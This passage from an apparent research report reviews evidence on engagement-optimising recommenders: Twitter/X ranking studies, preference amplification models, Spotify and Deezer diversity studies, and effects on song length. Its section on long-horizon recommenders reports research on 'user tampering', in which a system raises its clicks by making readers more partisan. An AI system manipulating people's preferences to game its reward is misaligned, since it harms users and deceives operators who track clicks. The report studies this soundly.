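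To find out whether a real feed has this gap, researchers need to know what people want as well as what they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

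Participants then answered questions about each tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order. They judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also said whether the tweet was hostile to the other side and how it made them feel about each side.

Some people choose to follow angry accounts, but that choice affects both the ranked tweets and the recent ones, so a difference between the two sets is more likely to come from the ranking. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) had also found that the ranking amplified emotional and toxic tweets, but people might have wanted those tweets. Asking people directly whether they want the tweets they are shown tests that possibility.

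The table shows the effect of the engagement ranking relative to the date-order feed, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other side in the tweet | | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | | −0.17 |
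| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments showed that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service than a date-order feed. But participants in the study by Milli and colleagues only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the date-order feed. The researchers had expected the engagement ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because companies test for features that bring people back. Readers did feel a little happier (0.12), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

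The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

This result only partly supports asking people what they want, because almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings towards the two parties also did not differ significantly between these two feeds. What people say they want can have its own faults, and a later section covers the alternatives to engagement.

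The analysis of this third feed was exploratory and used a tiny pool of tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so a real service might get different results. The main comparison is also limited because it captured one moment, participants were asked to consider every tweet when they would normally scroll past many, and they were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. I would put most weight on the finding that people spent more time but did not like the political tweets more, since those limits do not readily explain it.

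### X's ranking since then

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Nearly 5,000 people completed it. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, by 0.14 standard deviations on a combined measure of engagement, but their reported wellbeing did not change significantly.

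Some of their political opinions became more conservative, but hostility between the parties did not change significantly. This qualifies the earlier result, because people may feel worse about the other side just after reading a tweet without still feeling that way weeks later.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared 715 American users' X feeds with the values they said they held, such as caring for others, tradition or independence. The feeds came from September and October 2024, and a language model labelled the values that each post expressed. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with people's own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans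 (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans.

How well people's engagement matched their values depended on the kind of engagement. Posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Many replies are presumably arguments. Epstein and colleagues suggest that X's ranking, which weighted replies heavily, treated these arguments as interest and showed people more posts to argue with. They say this explanation still needs a causal test, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people.

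X may have begun to correct for part of this. Mick, a user who read the code released in December 2026, writes in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X now labels posts that fish for replies and gives them no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the change was live, because one switch is missing from the public code. The weight against posts that a viewer is likely to mark "not interested" has also grown, from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

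The code shows which actions X counts, but not whether people are glad of the result. The user studies described here all collected their data before X released its transformer-based ranker in January 2026, so they do not measure the present feed. Engagement on X is still growing, but *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026), published in December by the Polish technology site Spider's Web, makes the familiar objection that longer use improves the platform's statistics without necessarily showing that users are satisfied.

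### Functional misalignment

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) tries to explain a much wider range of harms by the same gap. Functional misalignment is a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour that an algorithm optimises and the human goals that its predictions should serve. Lerman calls it "functional, not intended" because the system does what its makers built it to do, and in this report's terms its harms are side effects.

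Lerman starts with the psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic reactions and slower deliberation. Fast reactions are more frequent and easier to predict, so a system trained on behaviour learns mostly from them. Feedback loops then strengthen whatever the system has learned. Across millions of people, this produces polarisation, distress and other harms that nobody chose.

The paper reports no new experiment, and the links in this chain have very different support.

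| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| What people engage with differs from what they say they want | Shown for political tweets by Milli and colleagues |
| Overloaded people rely more on mental shortcuts, which makes them easier to predict | Shown in a study of a question-and-answer site that Lerman cites |
| Recommenders therefore learn mainly from fast reactions | Argued from the links above |
| Ranking by past popularity magnifies small early differences | Shown in an experiment with a music chart, which was not personalised |
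| These processes together drive polarisation and poor mental health | Argued; Lerman acknowledges that the causal effect on mental health is disputed |

The last link has the weakest evidence. Gauthier and colleagues' seven-week experiment found no significant effect on hostility between parties, but it may have been too short to show one. An experiment on individuals also cannot detect a change that affects everyone on the platform, including the comparison group.

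The argument also relies on a sharper distinction between fast and slow thinking than the evidence supports. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by people's considered answers, the feed still favoured the reader's own side. People seem to want some partisanship even on reflection, so a recommender that perfectly served their considered preferences might leave it in place.

Lerman's practical conclusion holds despite these doubts, because it depends only on the first link. If clicks are a biased guide to what people want, collecting more of them and modelling them better will only reproduce the bias more accurately.

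### What engagement does reveal

Engagement is still some evidence of what people want. Someone who has skipped every gardening video for three years probably doesn't want another. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over survey answers, since people may say what sounds good, or what they think the researcher hopes to hear, and then do something else. Survey answers are also scarce, and a service may have thousands of clicks from a person who has never answered a question about what they wanted to see.

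Milli and colleagues accept this and describe engagement data as a valuable signal that companies should supplement. Epstein and colleagues' results suggest that likes and reposts deserve more trust than replies, because they were much better indicators of a person's values. In the simple model, too, the score always contains G. The danger comes from selecting very strictly on a score whose largest errors are bigger than any real difference in value.

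Whether more engagement means more benefit depends partly on what there is to recommend. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement and benefit can rise together when the more tempting items are also the more worthwhile ones, but can diverge when the tempting items are less worthwhile. The relationship can even differ within a single feed. Twitter's ranking selected political tweets that people liked less than the alternative, although they liked its selections as a whole slightly more.

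## How do feedback loops make recommendations and users drift?

A recommender learns from clicks that its own earlier recommendations helped to produce, because people can click only on what they see. Over many rounds, this feedback loop can greatly change what a feed shows or what a person wants. Exposure drift is a gradual change in what a person sees, whether or not their tastes change. Preference drift is a gradual change in what a person wants, caused at least partly by what they have seen. Both kinds of drift can produce the same pattern of clicks.

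### Drift with no change in taste

Suppose a feed starts with half cooking videos and half travel videos. One viewer always clicks on 60% of the cooking videos and 50% of the travel videos. In each new round, the system sets each category's share of the feed to its share of the previous round's clicks.

A first round of 100 videos gets 30 clicks on cooking and 25 on travel, so cooking gets 30/55, or 54.5%, of the second round. Each round multiplies the ratio of cooking to travel videos by 60/50 = 1.2, so after n rounds the ratio is 1.2ⁿ.

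| Rounds completed | Odds, cooking to travel | Cooking's share of the feed | Share of all videos clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 71% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 86% | 58.6% |
| 20 | 38.3 | 97% | 59.7% |

After ten rounds, only 14 videos in 100 are about travel, although the viewer would still click on half of the travel videos shown. The overall click rate has gone up, which a company tracking it would see as an improvement. Because 88% of the latest clicks were on cooking, someone reading the click history might conclude that the viewer had lost interest in travel. Restoring the even mix for one round would show that the viewer's preferences hadn't changed, since the viewer would again click on 60% of the cooking videos and 50% of the travel videos.

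The rule goes wrong because it measures liking by the number of clicks, which also depends on how often the system showed the category. If the system divided clicks by showings and set the shares in proportion to those rates, cooking would stay at 54.5%. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) describes a statistical correction of this kind, which gives more weight to a reaction the less likely the system was to observe it. Corrected estimates don't guarantee a varied feed, because a system that always showed the category with the highest click rate would still drop travel at once.

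Chance can also start the drift. Suppose the viewer likes both categories equally and clicks 20 times in a round. Chance would typically move cooking's share of those clicks about 11 percentage points away from half, and the next round would start from that new share. Nothing in the rule moves the shares back toward half, so one category eventually disappears.

### Facebook's model of preference amplification

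The viewer in that example never changes. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Facebook and Harvard worked out what happens if the viewer changes too.

Like other modern collaborative filtering systems, the recommender calculates a score, s, from one list of numbers for the person and another for the item. A score of zero means a predicted 50% chance that the person will like the item, and higher scores mean better chances. The system picks items at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be picked, then adjusts the person's list of numbers to fit their reaction.

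The crucial assumption is about the person. If an item has a positive score, they are slightly more likely to like it than the system predicts, and if it has a negative score, slightly less likely:

true probability = σ(s) + γ × α × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Here σ(s) is the system's prediction, γ is the person's sensitivity to influence (between 0 and 1), and α is a scaling factor that keeps the result a valid probability. The drift function r(s) peaks at a score of about 0.7 and then declines, on the assumption that people with firm opinions are hard to move.

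For a person with a sensitivity of 0.2 and an item with a score of 0.3, the system predicts a 57% chance of a like, but the true chance is 63%. In a simple version with one item and one number per list, the system then raises the score to about 0.35 and predicts 59%, but the true chance has risen to 65%. As this repeats, the prediction keeps rising but stays below the true chance, which also rises.

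Kalimeris and colleagues proved that this chase can't end at a stable point if the items vary along every dimension the system uses. At a stable point, the system would have nothing left to correct and would return to the same place after a small disturbance. Updates stop only at a list of zeros, which describes a person with no preferences, and even a slight preference moves the system away from it. This holds for any sensitivity above zero. If the item features are also uncorrelated, every non-zero score grows in size and keeps its sign, so mild likes and dislikes both become stronger. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), Facebook's plain-language account, explains that a slight preference for a category can lead to more and more recommendations from it.

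The theorem does not cover how fast this happens. In the one-item example, once the score reaches 2 and the system predicts an 88% chance of a like, the true chance is only 0.2 percentage points higher. The score never stops rising, but the rise becomes very slow.

In simulations with 100,000 items, the researchers made 1% of the items "problematic" and gave users initial tastes that leaned towards them. Users' chance of seeing these items kept rising, even when only 0.1% of items were problematic. The system first moved towards ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones, and then towards the problematic items themselves.

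Facebook also ran an experiment on real users of its video recommendations. It chose people for whom more than a quarter of the videos over a week contained borderline nudity, which its rules allowed. For about 37,000 of them, it multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and it left the scores unchanged for a second group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw fewer of these videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests that the feed had been showing them more of these videos than they wanted. It doesn't show that their tastes had drifted, since exposure drift alone would produce the same result.

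### When a displayed rating changes a person's own

Adomavicius and colleagues ran randomised experiments to test directly whether seeing a predicted rating influences the rating people give. Participants saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them, then gave their own. The researchers had made up some of these ratings and produced others by raising or lowering real predictions.

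Adomavicius and colleagues found that the predicted ratings shown to people influenced the ratings they gave to films, television programmes, songs and jokes. Raising the displayed prediction by one star on a five-star scale raised the participant's rating by about 0.35 stars. Faulty memory can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared when people had watched the programme minutes earlier.

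Participants in these experiments had no money at stake when they gave ratings, so the researchers also let people buy songs with real money, at a price they named between 0 and 99 cents. One extra star in the displayed prediction raised the price people offered by almost 20%, even though they had to sample each song first.

Adomavicius and colleagues call this effect preference pollution, because the altered ratings go back into the system as if they were independent evidence. Someone who would have given a film three stars might give it about 3.35 if the system predicts four. The prediction then looks wrong by 0.65 stars instead of a whole star, and the system trains on the inflated rating.

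The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the prediction. Graphical displays reduced the bias, but none removed it. Average ratings from other customers had about the same effect as personal predictions. A list of recommended items with no ratings produced no detectable bias. The result therefore applies more readily to a shop that shows star ratings next to its products than to a feed that plays the next video without showing a rating.

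The experiments also measured judgements made soon after people saw a number. Little research has followed people for days or weeks to see whether the effect lasts, and someone who overrates a song this afternoon may not want more songs like it next month. The experiments show that a recommender can influence what people say they like and what they will pay, but not that it changes their preferences lastingly.

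### An incentive to make people easier to please

Many recommenders are trained to predict only the user's next reaction. Others are trained to maximize total engagement over a long period, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which series of actions brings the most reward. YouTube and Meta have worked on such systems.

A recommendation system with a long horizon can sometimes get more clicks by changing the user's preferences. Suppose a news feed shows one article a day for 30 days, and the reader clicks on neutral articles half the time. Showing only neutral articles would bring an expected 15 clicks. Suppose also that the reader clicks on only 40% of angry partisan articles at first, but that five days of them would make the reader partisan enough to click on 70% afterwards. Showing only partisan articles would then bring an expected (5 × 0.4) + (25 × 0.7) = 19.5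 clicks. A system that looked only one day ahead would choose a neutral article on the first day, because 50% is more than 40%, but a system that counted clicks over the whole month would score higher by making the reader partisan.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that learned to do roughly this, which they call user tampering. They trace it to a chain of causes that the usual description of the problem leaves out. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Users' opinions therefore affect the system's reward even though it never observes them, and its recommendations can affect those opinions. They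 argue that no practical redesign of the recorded data would easily remove this link.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest that some tastes may be easier to satisfy than others because there is more content for them, or because strong preferences bring more engagement than lukewarm ones. In either case, the system gains by moving people towards the tastes that are easier to satisfy.

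The system can also gain without changing anyone if the readers who are hard to predict leave. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. An outside observer might think such a service had changed its readers, when many of them had left.

### Why short-sighted systems can still shift preferences

Designing a recommender to ignore long-term effects removes one incentive to change users, but their preferences can change anyway. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click still shows some kinds of items far more than others, and if people come to like what they see often, their tastes will shift toward those items. In Facebook's 2021 model, which has this structure, users' preferences grow even though the recommender never plans ahead.

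Carroll and colleagues compared a long-horizon recommender with a short-sighted one on the same simulated users. The long-horizon recommender pulled nearly everyone's preferences to one spot, and the short-sighted one pulled them towards the same spot less strongly. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. The researchers took their rule for how users' preferences change from earlier work, so the comparison shows what the two systems would do to people whose preferences follow that rule.

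A program meant to count only its current reward can also behave as if it were planning ahead. Krueger and colleagues gave such a program a repeated choice between two actions, taking and investing. Taking earned half a point more in the current round, but investing added a full point to the next round's reward. The program should always have chosen to take, but in three of five runs with one common learning method, it kept investing 80–90% of the time.

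This happened because the program credited its current action with a reward that the previous action had produced. It usually repeated its last action, so a round in which it invested mostly came after another such round and benefited from it. A feed could misassign credit in the same way. If weeks of outraged posts have made someone want more of them, today's outraged post gets the clicks, and the training data don't directly show that the earlier posts caused this.

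### How a feed with no harmful items can raise harm

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) shows why recommending only harmless items may not be enough to prevent harm. In the paper's model, a person either picks one of the recommended items, all of them harmless, or looks elsewhere, where harmful items are available. The chance of harm is the chance that the person looks elsewhere multiplied by the chance that they then choose something harmful.

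A hypothetical service can recommend thrillers or comedies to a user who clicks on the thrillers 90% of the time and the comedies 80% of the time. When the user doesn't click, they look elsewhere, and 10% of their choices there are extremely violent films, which count as harmful in this example. Recommending thrillers therefore gets more clicks and leads to harm less often, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time compared with 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% for comedies.

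If the person's tastes follow what they watch, 40% of their choices elsewhere might be extremely violent after some months of thrillers, compared with 5% after the same period of comedies. If the click rates stay the same, the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% with thrillers and 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% with comedies. Recommending thrillers instead of comedies therefore makes harm four times as likely, even though the service has never recommended an extremely violent film.

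Chee and colleagues prove that if a system treats tastes as fixed, subtracting a penalty for harm from its objective does not change the best policy, however large the penalty. Under that assumption, the only way to reduce harm is to keep people from looking elsewhere, which means recommending whatever they are most likely to click.

A more careful engineer might find the best recommendations for the person's present tastes, work out how those recommendations would change the tastes, and repeat. This method can fail just as badly. Once thrillers have raised the figure to 40%, the first step holds it there and compares thrillers with comedies. If this person now clicks on only 70% of comedies, switching appears to raise harm from 4% to 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. The method therefore keeps recommending thrillers, because it doesn't account for comedies bringing the 40% down. Chee and colleagues prove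 that the loss from this method, compared with the best policy, can be arbitrarily large.

Their own method chooses recommendations and resulting tastes together. They tested it on tastes learned from real film ratings, using 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres, and counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated any aspect of it "Severe". The results for science fiction were:

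| Policy | Clicks | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plans recommendations and tastes together | 81% | 3.7% |
| Assumes fixed tastes | 75% | 5.4% |
| Alternates between the two steps | 74% | 5.5% |
| Recommends at random | 39% | 12.9% |

In fantasy, the alternating method did as well as the joint one, at 3.4% harm each, so the failure is not inevitable. Random recommendations did worst in every genre because people ignored them and looked elsewhere. Even the naive policies therefore reduced harm compared with a random feed, and increased it only compared with a policy that accounted for changing tastes. The size of the problem also depends on how often real people turn from a disappointing feed to something worse, which the study assumes rather than measures. The best-performing policy reduces harm partly by steering people's tastes, which some would object to even for a good purpose.

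Weinsberg and Kalyanaraman worked on both this model and Facebook's 2021 model, but only this one assumes that each person has an inherent taste that keeps pulling them back. Under a technical condition, their preferences then settle at a single stable point. Whether preferences grow without end or settle therefore depends partly on whether people have a lasting taste of their own, which neither proof can establish.

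### A simulation with Amazon and Last.fm data

The loop can also affect a whole market. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) examined a pattern reported in earlier studies, where recommendations broaden what each person consumes but concentrate total demand on fewer items. They started from Amazon purchases from 2018 to 2020 and listening histories from the music service Last.fm from 2006 to 2008. After filtering, they had 1,021 shoppers with 1,448 items and 366 listeners with 9,254 artists.

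From that point, the researchers simulated the users. For each choice, a simulated user picked an item from a list of 20 recommendations with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently. Independent choices came from generally popular items, the user's own past favourites and unfamiliar items. The researchers retrained the recommender every month for two simulated years. They tested eight algorithms and five adoption rates, from 0 to 100%.

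They measured concentration for each person and for the whole market with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item gets equal consumption and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all of it. To see whether people were becoming more alike, they divided the number of items two people had both consumed by the number that either had consumed. Two shoppers who each bought ten products, four of them the same, would score 4/16 = 0.25.

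On Amazon, the results depended heavily on the algorithm. With SpectralCF, which looks for patterns in the whole network of shoppers and products, the market's Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. BPR and DCN-V2 also concentrated demand sharply, and with all three algorithms the overlap between shoppers more than doubled. When the adoption rate under SpectralCF rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee grew by 36%, while sales of an electrical outlet fell by 86%.

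ItemKNN hardly concentrated demand at all, and it sent some purchases to niche products. It recommends products that tend to occur together with ones the person already has, such as a camp stove for someone who bought a tent. A likely reason for the difference is that ItemKNN recommended a wider range of products, since products that an algorithm never recommends can't gain from people following its advice. In an initial accuracy test before the loop began, ItemKNN's recommendations covered 61% of the Amazon catalogue, compared with about 2% for SpectralCF, 4% for DCN-V2 and 7% for BPR. The other four algorithms covered between 39% and 71%.

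The effects on Last.fm were much milder. Overlap between listeners rose by 15% at most, and under ItemKNN it fell slightly. Popular music gained plays mainly because existing listeners repeated it, and it attracted almost no new listeners.

The results for individuals are harder to interpret. At the end of the two years, people who followed recommendations more often had a more even spread of consumption, especially on Last.fm. But at any given adoption rate, each person's consumption became more concentrated month by month. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the broadening is illusory.

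Attributing the monthly narrowing entirely to the recommender seems too strong, because it occurred at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody followed recommendations. Something else in the simulation must contribute, likely the rule for independent choices, which repeatedly offers people their past favourites. Comparison with people who never follow recommendations is a better way to isolate the recommender's effect, and it shows that the recommender made individual consumption more even. That need not mean people explored more, since the measure covers only items a person has consumed. Someone who divided their listening more equally among the same ten artists would also score as more diverse.

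### What simulated users leave out

Researchers rely on simulation largely because real recommendation systems are hard to study. *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (Krauth, 2022) explains that an experiment on a large service can require several engineering teams and may cost the company revenue, that outsiders rarely get the data, and that even insiders observe users' happiness only through proxies such as clicks. In a simulation, researchers can test different recommenders on the same simulated users over simulated years, and they know exactly what each user wants because they set the users' preferences.

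*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) confirms that some algorithms reduce diversity over time. Its simulated users pick one item at random from a list of 30 and rate it about four stars out of five. The main weakness is that these users never reject the whole list, get bored or leave. The simulation can therefore show how an algorithm responds to users who always choose something, but not how real users would respond to the algorithm.

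Changing how simulated users choose items can even reverse the direction of drift. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) simulates users with individual tastes, and extreme items appeal strongly to only a few of them. A user who blindly followed recommendations could end up at extreme content, but when users could choose, most seldom picked it. The recommender learned from those choices and could then show extreme items less often.

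The strength of the drift is an assumption too. Kalimeris and colleagues tried sensitivities from 0.2 to 0.8, and Chee and colleagues chose how strongly each viewing pulls on a person's tastes. Neither team estimated these numbers by following real people, so their results don't show whether a typical person's tastes would shift noticeably in a month, in ten years or never. Field data from services such as Spotify and TikTok can narrow the range, but when Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had measured how much unwanted influence recommenders have on people's preferences in practice.

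## What have recommendations done to listening and music on Spotify?

On Spotify, people hear a narrower range of music when the service picks the songs than when they pick for themselves. The largest study of this is now old. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) covers about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million listeners in July 2019.

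To measure a listener's range, they first needed to know how alike any two songs are. Spotify's software learns this from more than 850 million playlists, mostly built by users, by trying to predict each song from the songs around it. It gives every song a position in a space with 40 dimensions, and songs that often share a playlist end up close together. The researchers averaged the positions of everything a person had played to find the centre of that person's listening. They then calculated how far each song's direction differed from the direction of the centre:

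score = average, over all plays, of cos(angle between the song and the centre)

A high score means a narrow range of listening. Someone who divides their plays equally between two songs that lie 20 degrees apart scores cos 10° = 0.98. If the two songs lie at right angles, the score is cos 45° = 0.71. A count of songs would not show this difference, because two Beatles songs would look as varied as a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

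Each subscriber received one score for the range of music they had found themselves, through searches or their own collections, and another for the range of music Spotify had selected. For the vast majority, Spotify's selections were narrower. However, the second score does not separate playlists edited by Spotify's staff from personalised playlists and automatic radio stations.

The comparison doesn't show that recommendations narrow anyone's taste. People may turn to automatic radio when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they feel adventurous. People with broad tastes may also have less use for recommendations. *Mechanisms of cultural diversity in urban populations*, a study of music listening in three countries, interprets earlier findings this way.

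Anderson and colleagues found that listeners whose range grew between July 2018 and July 2019 also shifted from Spotify's selections towards their own playlists, but something else could have caused both changes. In *Disrupted routines anticipate musical exploration*, Kim, Askin and Evans (2024) found that people's listening became more varied when they visited new places, and again during the COVID-19 lockdowns.

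### Why narrowing is probably not Spotify's goal

Anderson and colleagues also checked who was still using Spotify a year later, and which free users had subscribed. They compared people who played similar numbers of songs, so the results don't just reflect how much people listened. The table shows differences from the average rate, in percentage points.

| Group | Narrowest listeners | Broadest listeners |
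|---|---|---|
| Least active subscribers: share who left | 30 above | 5 above |
| Highly active subscribers: share who left | 3 above | 7 below |
| Most active free users: share who subscribed | 3 above | 38 above |

Subscriptions bring in about 88% of Spotify's revenue, according to *Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2025), an economic study of the recorded music industry. If narrow listening causes people to leave, a recommender that narrows listening costs Spotify money. Narrow listening may not have this effect, since keen music lovers might both listen widely and keep their subscriptions for other reasons. Even then, Spotify would gain nothing from the narrowness itself. Either way, the narrowing looks like a side effect of choosing songs that people are likely to play.

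An experiment in the same paper shows why a company might keep such a recommender anyway. For a week, the researchers varied the order of songs in seven Spotify playlists, each covering a decade of music, for 540,000 users of the free version. Ordering songs by similarity to a person's past listening instead of by popularity raised plays by 26% among narrow listeners and by 10% among broad ones. The test was too short to show whether users later left.

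All five authors were affiliated with Spotify, so people at the company have known about this pattern since at least 2020. If Spotify's recommendations still narrow listening, the company can hardly say it didn't foresee the effect.

### The podcast experiment

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment that tested whether personalisation narrows listening. The experiment ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 and included 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. All of them saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a model chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country.

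Personalised recommendations raised podcast plays by 28.90%, from about 77 to 99 per thousand users. Nearly all of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. People who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

The researchers measured each listener's variety with Shannon entropy, using the share, s, of their plays that fell into each of 13 categories, such as comedy or true crime:

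entropy = −Σ s × ln(s)

Someone who plays only comedy has an entropy of 0, and someone who splits their plays equally between comedy and news has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower in the personalised group.

That figure is not strictly a causal effect, because personalisation also changed who was listening. Suppose two groups each have 100 similar people who play podcasts, with an average entropy of 0.6. In the second group, recommendations also attract 36 newcomers, who mostly try a single show and average 0.3. The second group's overall average is then (100 × 0.6 + 36 × 0.3)/136 = 0.52, which is 13% lower than the first group's, although nobody has narrowed their listening.

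Holtz and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating the effect on people who would have played a podcast under either system. Personalisation lowered their entropy by 0.070, almost the same as the uncorrected difference, so newcomers probably don't explain the result. The correction assumes that age, gender and account age are enough to identify comparable people. When the researchers instead included everyone and gave non-listeners an entropy of zero, personalisation raised average entropy by 21%, because more people listened to podcasts.

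Each person's listening became less varied, but differences between listeners grew. The researchers measured how far each person's mix of categories was from the group's average, and this distance rose by 5.96%. Plays were also spread more evenly across podcasts. These results are partly due to the comparison group, in which people with the same demographic details all saw the same ten shows. An earlier field experiment on product sales, by Lee and Hosanagar, found roughly the reverse. Recommendations left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher but concentrated total demand. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the recommender, what it is compared with and how variety is measured.

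### Did the change last?

Holtz and colleagues tracked the same people until mid-July 2019. The differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of lasting preference drift.

The experiment was a fairly weak test, however. The recommendations lasted two weeks at most, and the row disappeared as soon as a person played or followed any podcast. The ten suggestions also never changed in response to what people did, so the feedback loop could not operate. In late May, Spotify introduced the personalised row for all users, in a less prominent position. Both groups then received the same treatment, so any remaining difference was likely to fade.

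One result does suggest some wider influence during the experiment. The personalised group played 10% more podcasts from other parts of the app, and those who did so had about 3% less variety there. The researchers think recommendations may have changed what people looked for. Another explanation is that people returned to a show they had found in the row and had to play it from elsewhere in the app because the row was gone.

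Recommendations can also broaden taste if they are designed to. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) reports a 12-week study of 110 people from southern Europe, most of whom didn't know or like electronic music. On weekdays for four weeks, they received a mix of electronic music with either high or low diversity. The researchers found that diverse recommendations made people more open to the genre, and they attribute some long-term changes in attitude to those recommendations. However, the participants were paid, and an ordinary user might skip the same mix.

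### More novelty within a smaller range

Newer evidence comes mainly from Deezer, a French competitor of Spotify. In *Reframing the filter bubble through diverse scale effects in online music consumption*, Shakespeare, Chareyron and Roth (2025) examined the listening histories of about 50,000 users. They concluded that algorithms may introduce people to more new music than they find on their own, but that the new music is more similar in kind. This could explain why studies disagree, since a fan of 1970s soul who hears thirty unfamiliar soul singers in a month would score high on a measure of new artists but low on a measure of new genres.

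The effect also varies between people. *Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) studied 8,639 French Deezer subscribers throughout 2019. About 62% belonged to a group that typically chose 94% of their music themselves and took 2% from algorithms. At a given level of activity, these listeners repeated songs more than people who used recommendations. Algorithms and human editors could also have opposite effects on listening, depending on the type of user. This is a reason for caution about Anderson and colleagues' results, which combine personalised and edited playlists.

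Streaming itself may have widened listening even if its recommendations are narrow. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Datta and others, which followed listeners across many services and found that people played more music, and a greater variety of it, after they adopted streaming. Subscribers can try an unfamiliar album without paying extra. Recommendations also supplied only part of what people heard. Algorithmic playlists and radio accounted for about 18% of plays in the 2018 sessions that Schnidman analysed.

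### Shorter songs

Recommendations can change the music people make as well as the music they choose. Schnidman estimates that songs on the American Billboard Hot 100 became about 40 seconds shorter as streaming and then Spotify's recommender arrived. This is only a correlation, and other things also changed over those years.

Spotify's payment rule is one possible cause of shorter songs. A play earns royalties once it lasts more than 30 seconds, and each song's share of the money is its share of all such plays. An hour of listening produces 15 paid plays if the songs are four minutes long and 20 if they are three minutes long. Labels would therefore have a reason to prefer short songs even if Spotify had no recommender.

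The recommender may add to this pressure to make shorter songs. Spotify's system reportedly favours songs that people finish, which gives short songs an advantage. Schnidman writes that music executives have confirmed choosing shorter and more danceable songs to suit the system. Listeners' preferences don't seem to explain the change, since their preferred song length increased slightly between 2017 and 2021.

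To isolate the recommender's effect, Schnidman modeled the market using data from 2018. In the model, each label decides whether to release a song by comparing its expected revenue with its cost, which Schnidman estimates at about $170,000 for a song that reaches Spotify's daily top 200. Revenue depends on how likely Spotify is to recommend the song and how likely people are to play it. Schnidman then replaced the recommender in the model with random recommendations and checked which of 1,053 songs would still have made a profit.

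In Schnidman's model, 274 of the 1,053 songs would not be released without targeted recommendations. These songs averaged 184 seconds, compared with 217 seconds for the rest. Schnidman summarises the result as songs being 33 seconds longer without targeted recommendations, but 33 seconds is the difference between the two groups. Removing the 274 songs would raise the overall average by only about nine seconds, from about 208 to 217. Labels in the model can only choose whether to release a song, not change its length, so the model leaves out musicians who shorten their songs, for example by cutting a verse.

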